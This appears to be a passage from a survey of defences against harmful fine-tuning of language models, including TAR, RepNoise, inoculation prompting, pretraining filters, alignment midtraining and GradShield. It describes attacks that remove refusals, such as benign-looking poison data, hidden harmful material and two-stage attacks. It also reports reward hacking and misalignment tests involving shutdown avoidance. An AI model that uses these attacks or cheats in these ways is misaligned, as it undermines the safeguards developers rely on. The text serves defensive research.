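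1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. At intervals along the way, calculate an outer loss on different harmful data. This loss is low if the safeguard still works.
3. Average the gradients of the outer loss and apply them to the model as it was before the simulated attack.
4. In the same update, penalise loss of ability on harmless text and changes in how the model represents it.

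The whole objective is

λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is the outer loss, L_retain is the penalty for changes on harmless text, and attack(θ) gives the weights after a simulated attack. The third step in the loop is an approximation. It treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so that the developer doesn't have to differentiate through 64 steps of training.

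The choice of outer loss made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues first reversed the sign of the attacker's loss, so that the defender's training would increase it. The attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the inner loop but stayed low in the later ones. They then switched to a loss that rewards high entropy, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly across the vocabulary when given hazardous text. After enough training with this loss, the simulated attacks failed throughout.

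The goal of the main experiments was to keep hazardous knowledge out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions served as a proxy for this knowledge, and guessing gives 25%. The table shows accuracy before any attack and the average after 24 to 26 attacks, most of which lasted 500 steps.

| Subject | Hazardous, no defence | Hazardous, TAR before attacks | Hazardous, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
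|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The best of the other methods let accuracy on the biosecurity questions climb back to 61.3%. TAR therefore resists the attacks much better, but its loss of general knowledge is hard to reconcile with the stability condition. A smaller λ_TR kept more of that knowledge (62.5% for biosecurity) but let accuracy on the hazardous questions rise to 39.9% after the attacks. The models could still learn harmless material. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its accuracy on hazardous questions rose by only two points.

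The protection also lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one 1,000-step attack, the loss on hazardous text never fell below 7, while a model with a different safeguard lost its protection in under 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps, longer loops gave longer-lasting protection.

When TAR is used to protect refusals, its outer loss is low if the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. TAR helped much less with refusals than with blocking the learning of facts. Averaged over five attacks, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. TAR also made the model worse before any attack, raising the attack success rate from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowering the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. Refusals may be harder to protect, although the refusal experiment used only 100 rounds of the loop instead of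 750.

### Removing what harmful training builds on

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove the internal information that a model would need to relearn harmful answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a change of aim, from keeping a model's outputs safe to making its harmful abilities hard to recover. Rosati and colleagues minimise a loss with three parts:

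loss on harmless data − β × loss on harmful data + α × distance from noise

The first part preserves ordinary abilities. The second makes harmful answers less probable. The third pushes the model's representations of harmful text closer to random noise at each layer. If the representations were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text for later layers to use.

The third part is necessary because a model can give harmful answers a low probability and still represent harmful text in detail, which lets it relearn those answers quickly. Rosati and colleagues tested this by leaving that part out. The table gives average harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7b-chat, whose score started at 0.05.

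| Defence | After 1,000 harmful examples, lowest learning rate | After 10,000 harmful examples, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| First two parts of the loss | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| All three parts (RepNoise) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise also worked in a test with toxic text, where attacks using 351 training examples raised the undefended model's toxicity score from 0.24 to as much as 0.74. The RepNoise model scored 0.17 before the attacks and at most 0.07 after them. Retests have been less favourable. In those by Huang and colleagues, for example, RepNoise did little better than ordinary safety training.

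In Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), harmful fine-tuning succeeds but ruins the model. The defender pairs harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, then trains the model on these pairs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For example, a question about killing someone is paired with instructions for making coffee. The defender needs harmful requests, but no harmful answers or simulated attacks.

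The probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to one, so an attacker who makes the harmful answer more probable must make others less probable. This mainly affects the refusal in an ordinary aligned model, but in a model with Self-Degraded Defense it mainly affects the well-written, unrelated answer the model was trained to give, such as one about coffee. Chen and colleagues argue that training against high-quality answers damages the model's general ability, so it can no longer follow any instructions, including harmful ones. They report that this happened in their experiments, and that the model kept its abilities after harmless fine-tuning.

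The theory behind this is weaker than the reported result. Chen and colleagues represent a language model as a feature selector with a simple classifier on top, and prove that harmful training lowers general ability under some parameter settings, but they don't prove that their training method produces those settings. Also, an attack makes the coffee answer less probable only as a reply to a harmful request, so the model could in principle learn that change without getting worse at answering questions about coffee.

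CTRAP, a related method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, trains for collapse more directly. It simulates a harmful step and then teaches the altered model to answer ordinary requests with a fixed string such as "error error". Any defence based on collapse has a drawback for a fine-tuning service, because a customer whose data accidentally contained a few harmful examples could end up with a useless model.

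### Changing how a model explains the examples

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data and changes only the instructions that come with them. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues applied it to the insecure-code dataset. They trained a model with a system prompt saying it was a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it without the prompt. It very rarely gave misaligned answers.

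The method can also suppress one trait while letting the model learn another from the same examples. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

The same examples have less effect here partly because the instruction makes the answers less surprising. Suppose it raises the probability of an answer's first token from 1% to 60%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.5, and the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.99 to 0.40. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour across all prompts. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that texts with less surprising keywords had weaker effects on unrelated prompts. The model can also learn to associate the behaviour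 with the instruction, so part of what it learns applies only when the instruction is present.

In another 2025 paper on the method, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that strongly elicited a behaviour before training were better at suppressing it afterwards. This supports the explanation based on surprise, because such instructions leave the model less to learn.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task instead of solving it. They repeated the reinforcement learning that had made their models misaligned, but changed one line of the system prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

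Inoculation prompting needs no additional harmful examples, but the developer must know which behaviour to name and control the training prompts. It probably would not help if someone later trained the model on similar data without the instruction. The model also still learns the behaviour, and prompts that resemble the instruction can trigger it. The inoculated model easily became misaligned when told that it was evil, and became somewhat misaligned when told that it wrote insecure code, or even secure code.

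### From a small harmful set to new harmful data

A defender can't collect every harmful example an attacker might use, so these methods have to protect a model against examples they did not include. Booster provides the best evidence on how much harmful data this takes. Huang and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples in the safety training, then ran the same kind of attack each time.

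| Harmful examples in safety training | Unsafe answers after attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9% |
| 10 | 61.0% |
| 20 | 54.0% |
| 50 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.0% |

The drop between 20 and 50 examples is far larger than the differences between supposedly identical runs. Using too few harmful examples may even be worse than using none, since ordinary safety training gave 33.7% in the main experiment.

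The training used only 50 harmful examples but repeated them many times. With Booster's default settings, safety training takes 10,000 steps. If each step used ten harmful examples, the model would train on each one about 2,000 times.

Booster also seems to need far more safety examples than harmful ones. When Nguyen and colleagues cut both sets from 4,972 to 1,000 examples each, Booster's average rate of harmful answers across three tasks rose from 13.1% to 39.3%. One thousand harmful examples should have been plenty, so the likely cause is either having fewer safety examples or the shorter training that came with it. Antibody's average stayed much lower, rising from 1.3% to 6.4%.

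Nguyen and colleagues also found a problem with the data in earlier studies. The harmful examples for safety training, the attack and the final test all came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, and some examples appeared in more than one set. Booster's safety training may therefore have included some of the attack examples. When Nguyen and colleagues separated the three sets, Booster still reduced harmful answers on the mathematics task from 23.9% to 9.1%. Overlap can't explain the whole benefit, but all the harmful examples still came from one family of datasets.

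The table compares the harmful data that defenders used with the harmful data in the later attacks.

| Method | Defender's harmful data | Attacker's harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 5 to 5,000 BeaverTails examples | Other BeaverTails examples, with some overlap |
| Antibody | 4,972 BeaverTails examples | Separate BeaverTails examples |
| RepNoise, questions | BeaverTails examples | BeaverTails examples |
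| TAR, biosecurity | About 62,000 passages from two sources | The same sources and an unseen dataset |
| TAR, refusals | Rejected answers from Anthropic conversations | 541 examples from a different collection |

Rosati and colleagues therefore claim only that RepNoise generalizes to kinds of harm the defence did not cover as long as they come from the same distribution as the attack data. A model protected against BeaverTails questions might still be vulnerable to harmful examples written in a different style.

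Nguyen and colleagues also added 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' work to the fine-tuning data. Antibody still gave these lower scores than the harmless examples, and the gap widened during training. This shows that the weights can distinguish unfamiliar harmful data from harmless data, but the test measured only the scores, not the model's answers.

TAR had the hardest tests. It withstood attacks that used biosecurity text from an unseen dataset, so its protection extended beyond the passages used in its simulations. It was less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. On refusals, where the attack data came from a different collection, the improvement was under nine points.

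TAR was less able to resist attacks that used the data in new ways than attacks that used new text. Attackers defeated an early version by combining hazardous and harmless data in two stages, which raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, the 500-step attacks raised accuracy to only 29.7%.

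## Safety measures in pretraining and midtraining

Booster, TAR and RepNoise all start from a model that has finished pretraining. A developer can act earlier by changing the text the model learns from. Ji and colleagues argue that models are elastic, meaning that later training tends to pull them back toward their pretrained behaviour. If so, changes to pretraining should last longer. But these changes often involve millions of documents, so the effect per example can be small even if it lasts.

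### Removing dangerous knowledge

The simplest early measure is to leave dangerous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning information relevant to biological weapons, and tested for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology.

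The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used the classifier during midtraining and removed only 5.0% of the midtraining documents, so nearly half of those flagged were probably harmless.

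The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents twice, for a total of about 10,000 gradient steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's representations of dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, citing earlier work in which it struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent.

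The protection is durable, but it requires removing a lot of data. If the flagged documents were of average length, the strict filter removed about 42 billion tokens from pretraining, over 100 times as many as the attack used. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can also run more at little extra cost, but O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain, since the biology documents and questions came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

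Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format where the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Before the attack, the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

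Filtering does not help when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An assistant with a search tool could find the missing information in the same way. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

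The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject during midtraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with biological concepts that helped them guess.

### Toxic text and later control

Filtering is less effective at preventing a kind of behaviour. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile, a large pretraining dataset, reduced a model's toxic output by an average of 18% across three measures. The model also became about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

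Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this ability to recognise toxicity is worth keeping because post-training can use it. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they ran the training twice for each mixture.

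Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. An entanglement near 1 means suppressing the concept will also disturb another concept. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should be hard to detoxify without side effects.

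The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. "Steering" means steering away from the toxicity direction. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text indicates how much each treatment reduces general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
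| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic but became less toxic than the clean model under every treatment. Its lowest toxicity score, 2.6, came with a large loss of general ability. In a fairer comparison, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering and lost less general ability. The toxic data helped supervised fine-tuning very little. The benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data for steering and 15% for preference training, then shrank.

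Toxicity that is easy to remove may also be easy to bring back, but Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the treated models on toxic data to test this. O'Brien and colleagues provide some related evidence from models that another group had pretrained with harmful text filtered out or rewritten. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

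O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts appear in only a few documents, and a model can't easily work them out without seeing those documents. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare knowledge, so a model can learn either from almost any large body of text. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

A developer can therefore act on both findings by removing instructions for a dangerous laboratory method and keeping abusive forum posts. The findings could conflict if the same documents teach a model both how to do something dangerous and how to recognise a request for it. A very broad biology filter might leave a model ignorant of the method but also less able to tell which questions it should refuse. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments can't show whether this happens, because the models had no training as assistants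 and the tests did not measure refusals.

### When to start

Developers can also keep the subject matter of harmful text but change how the model encounters it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used three such interventions:

- rewriting harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger;
- turning the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request;
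- scattering a special marker through harmful text, so that the model learns to predict the marker when harmful content is likely.

The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The interventions started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and any text before that point was all safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe text, which amounts to pure filtering. The researchers trained one set of models with all three interventions and another without the marker.

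In standard use, the models were safest when the interventions started at 20% or 60%, both after pretraining and after instruction training. Before instruction training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which agrees with Li and colleagues' argument for keeping some bad data. The differences became clearer after Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Starting at 20% then gave the best results.

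The researchers used the marker to control the output with a method called SafeBeam, which generates ten continuations at once and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. Starting at 0% was usually best with this method, and gave the safest model both before and after the mathematics fine-tuning. However, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60% against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to get around refusals. Like the secret prompt in *BackdoorAlign*, SafeBeam protects a model only while the company controls how it runs.

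These results don't support the idea that earlier examples have a greater effect. A model that started at 60% had 240 billion tokens left, so it saw about two-fifths as much intervention data as one that started at 0%, yet it was safer in standard use before the mathematics fine-tuning. Because the start time and the amount of data changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, so the amount can't explain the whole pattern. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

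They also trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to tell safe from harmful text. The classifier did better the earlier the interventions started, especially when the training data included the marker. So the model that separated safe and harmful text most clearly was not the safest in standard use. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model can keep its refusal signal and still comply with harmful requests.

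The interventions did not noticeably reduce general ability. All four starting points had average scores between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven tests. But the only later fine-tuning was on mathematics, so the study doesn't show which starting point best protects a model against harmful data.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deception. A model trained to answer as an AI assistant might get its idea of how an assistant behaves from this text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same model size and amount of ordinary data as *Deep Ignorance*. It added roughly 7.5 million documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and does the right thing. The documents took many forms, including news articles,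 lectures and film plots, and made up about 1% of the tokens.

Each scenario in the test offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Without the added documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding the documents reduced it to 9%. The added documents included about 2,800 on situations similar to each scenario, so a large effect is not surprising. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other questions for which the researchers wrote no documents.

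Much of the effect persisted after ordinary post-training. The researchers trained all the models on 2.15 million example conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. The model with the added documents also scored about four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

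Adding the documents only after midtraining worked nearly as well. One model received just 500 million tokens of them at that stage, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. After post-training, its misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of the documents throughout. An eleventh of the material, or roughly 700,000 documents, gave most of the benefit when added late.

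Harmless fine-tuning seems to expose what a model learned before post-training. A December 2025 post on the same project, *Alignment pretraining*, reports that such fine-tuning moved models back toward the misalignment rates they had after midtraining. Models trained on added documents about misbehaving AI became more misaligned, while those trained on only positive documents became more aligned. Elasticity would predict this, and it gives developers a reason to improve a model's behaviour before post-training, even if post-training could produce the same test scores.

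But Tice and colleagues found that the documents did not reduce emergent misalignment. Making a model better behaved before fine-tuning is therefore not enough to change what it learns from narrow bad data.

The benefit also shrank in a larger model with more demanding training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on documents about misaligned AI and gave a third neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no safety training.

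On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most tests of realistic conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained without them. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

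The researchers acknowledge that the number of documents may have been too small. But if good and bad examples of AI behaviour have the same effect, the effect probably comes from the subject of the documents rather than the conduct they describe. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures might help a model recognise such failures and so learn good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This would resemble the benefit that Li and colleagues found from toxic text.

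A value that has little support elsewhere in the training data can fade quickly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about the same subject. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The initial comparison also favours documents, because the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and the second from only 0.19 million tokens of answers.

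### Stated principles and conflicting examples

Some developers hope that documents explaining a set of principles will determine what a model learns from later examples, including how to act in situations the examples don't cover. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter for sharing the work fairly, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

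They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens from one of the two sets, then gave it basic instruction training. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In a second version, 164 of these examples (2%) favoured the motive that the model had not seen in midtraining. They tested the model on new assignments in which the two motives led to different choices.

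| Motive in the midtraining documents | Choices following it, no conflicting examples | Choices following it, 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest price | 92% | 46% |

When the fine-tuning data fitted both motives, the documents largely determined which one the model learned. But 164 conflicting examples were enough to reverse its preference. The paper gives their total length as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another; either is less than 0.05% of the midtraining text.

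The remaining 8,028 examples did little to dilute the conflicting ones, because they were consistent with either motive. Similarly, in Clarke and colleagues' regression model, clean data that don't contradict the poison drop out of the formula. More midtraining didn't solve the problem. Across three models and up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining, the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than the amount of midtraining.

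After the conflicting fine-tuning, the charter-trained model followed the charter less and less as Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter required. An ordinary conversation would not have revealed this change, because the model's answers still described the rules correctly and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as those of the version that followed the charter.

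The documents also had limited influence on rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time with midtraining on the charter and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when midtraining documents only described the rules instead of showing clerks applying the two clauses. In a separate test with an invented programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before it.

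Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a Gemma 4 model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% when followed by training on supervised examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from one training run per setting in a simple invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a June 2026 post, reports a more favourable result. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them, and according to the post, the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.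 This is consistent with the charter experiments, where the model reliably learned the rules it was shown in demonstrations.

Midtraining can also prepare a model for bad data that a developer expects to use later. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses midtraining documents to link a new token to risky advice, so that the model gives less of that advice under an ordinary prompt. The model had still learned the behaviour, as with inoculation prompts: when the researchers put the token in the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the same level as in a model trained without those documents.

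## How defences fare as harmful training data grows

Developers control how much text goes into midtraining, but not how much harmful data someone else trains the model on afterwards. Most tests of defences fix that amount in advance, but an attacker can use more examples or train on the same ones for longer. A defence that works against 100 harmful examples may therefore not work against 10,000.

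### How good a filter has to be

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can screen their data first. Suppose that n* harmful examples are enough to remove a model's refusals and that a customer submits N of them. If the filter catches a share c, then N(1 − c) get through. The defence holds only if that number is below n*, which means

c > 1 − n*/N

Ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If we therefore set n* = 10, a filter can miss at most nine harmful examples. It must catch more than 99% of them when the customer submits 1,000, and more than 99.99% when the customer submits 100,000. A filter that catches 99% is safe only while the customer submits fewer than 1,000 harmful examples.

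This calculation assumes that n* stays fixed as N grows. The best support comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without a trigger, clean data can dilute the harmful examples. If a model lost its refusals only when it saw at least one harmful example for every 100 clean ones, then with 100,000 of each, a defence would need to catch just over 99% of the harmful examples rather than 99.99%. The value of n* also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

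A filter that looks for openly harmful text will miss examples that look harmless. Many of these do little damage, but He and colleagues found 100 harmless-looking examples that weakened refusals as much as 100 harmful ones. A filter can therefore catch most openly harmful text and still offer little protection against examples like these.

### Filtering by effect instead of content

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by how training on it would change the model's first word. They define a safety measure, S, as the model's raw score for starting its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot") minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". The score for a training example x is

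score(x) = ⟨g(x), ∇S⟩

where g(x) is the gradient for that example, after any rescaling by the optimiser, and ∇S is the gradient of the safety measure. Training moves the weights against g(x), so a high score means that learning x would make "Sure" more likely relative to "I". The method needs only one harmful request. Scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

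The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data and runs a safety test. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, the provider removes the examples that score above a cutoff, fine-tunes the original model on the rest and tests again. The provider lowers the cutoff if the new model is still unsafe and raises it if the model does badly at the customer's task. After a set number of failed rounds, the provider rejects the job.

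Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 98% with no filter, 75% with OpenAI's moderation tool, 7% with Llama Guard (a model that classifies unsafe text) and 1% with GradShield. When the 100 added examples contained nothing openly harmful, the rate was 29% with the moderation tool, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

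They also varied the number of harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000, which is the closest available test of the filter calculation.

| Harmful examples out of 1,000 | No filter | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | – |
| 300 | 98% | 2% | – |
| 500 | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 700 | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 900 | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The 25% in the last row is well above the 6% ceiling that the paper's abstract gives for GradShield. The method sets its cutoff from the distribution of scores in the customer's data, and doing this is probably harder when most of that data is harmful.

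These figures are attack success rates, so they don't directly measure how many harmful examples the filter caught. If n* were ten here too, the filter must have caught more than 96.7% of 300 harmful examples and more than 98.6% of 700. These are rough estimates, because n* could be quite different with this model and data. Nobody has tested the filter on 100,000 harmful examples.

The procedure also depends on the safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume is accurate. They exclude backdoors and data written in code. A backdoored model would pass the test by refusing harmful requests, so the provider would never start filtering.

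### Harmful material inside harmless examples

Most filters accept or reject whole examples. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied training examples that combine harmful material with an ordinary task. Two guard models blocked far fewer of these than of the same harmful examples alone. Removing every mixed example would also remove useful data, so the researchers tried to stop the model being trained from learning the harmful parts.

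They compare two reference models, one aligned and one that they had made unsafe by fine-tuning it on 2,500 harmful examples. At the settings they used, each token's gradient gets a weight of approximately

weight ≈ min(1, 2p_a / (p_a + p_u))

where p_a is the token's probability under the aligned model and p_u its probability under the unsafe one. A token that both models find equally likely gets full weight. One that the aligned model gives 1% and the unsafe model 60% gets about 3%. The method resembles the restrained loss of Qi, Panda and colleagues, but it doesn't assume that the harmful part comes at the start of the answer.

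The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, some of which contained hidden harmful material.

| Share of examples with hidden harmful material | Ordinary fine-tuning | With two reference models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.8% | 16.3% |
| 5% | 51.5% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 81.2% | 33.3% |

The defence roughly halved the damage at low shares of altered examples and cut it by more than half at 100%, but it never brought the rate close to zero. Results for other models and tasks varied widely. With all the examples altered, the protected Llama-2 model had an attack success rate of 1.3% on the mathematics data, while a protected Gemma model reached 75.4% when the ordinary task was summarising dialogue.

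The defence worked much better against plain harmful data. When An and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 openly harmful examples, it cut attack success rates from 88–95% to 2–4%. The unsafe reference model that the defence uses also needed fewer harmful examples than the 2,500 they had trained it on. In a test on a different harmful dataset, training it on 500 raised Llama-2's attack success rate only from 14.3% to 15.1%, though training it on 250 raised the rate to 19.8%. They warn that the defence could fail on kinds of harm that the reference model never learned.

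### More harmful examples in the same dataset

An earlier paper, *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), compared several defences as the harmful data grew. It trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes on 5,000 film reviews and harmful examples. Vaccine and RepNoise act before this fine-tuning. Lisa acts during it, by alternating between the customer's data and safety data. Antidote acts afterwards, using 2,000 harmful examples to find the weights that contribute most to harmful text and then setting them to zero. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

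| Harmful examples out of 5,000 | No defence | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 44.8% | 42.4% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| 250 | 76.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| 1,000 | 79.4% | 81.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| 2,500 | 80.2% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 72.1% | 64.5% |

Vaccine and RepNoise helped when the data were harmless, but 250 harmful examples cancelled the benefit. Lisa gave less protection as the amount of harmful data grew. Antidote's results barely changed between 250 and 2,500 harmful examples, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know how much harmful data to expect. But nearly two-thirds of the repaired model's answers were unsafe across that range.

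The training conditions were hard on every method. Twenty passes over film reviews alone made more than half of the undefended model's answers unsafe. Huang and colleagues chose long training because they found that earlier defences worked only with low learning rates or few passes, and that some customers' tasks need more training than that.

### Why longer training weakens defences

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this weakness comes from the way researchers design defences. They examined 15 methods and found that each protects a model against a limited version of a future attack. Some train the model to stay safe when its weights or internal representations change by a small amount:

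minimise, over θ, the largest value of L(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ

Here L is the loss on safe and useful behaviour, and Δ is the set of changes that the defence covers. A second group of methods simulates an attack and trains the model to do well after it. Booster simulates one step, and TAR simulates 64. A third group removes information from the model's representations of harmful text, and a fourth makes the model lose general ability if it learns harmful behaviour.

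In all four cases, the defender stops training when it releases the model. After that, nothing keeps the weights inside Δ or limits an attacker to 64 steps. The defender can't solve this by training longer, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released model.

By this argument, the protection is not guaranteed beyond the conditions it was designed for, but it may still hold there. TAR, for example, withstood a 1,000-step attack. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how long a defence lasts.

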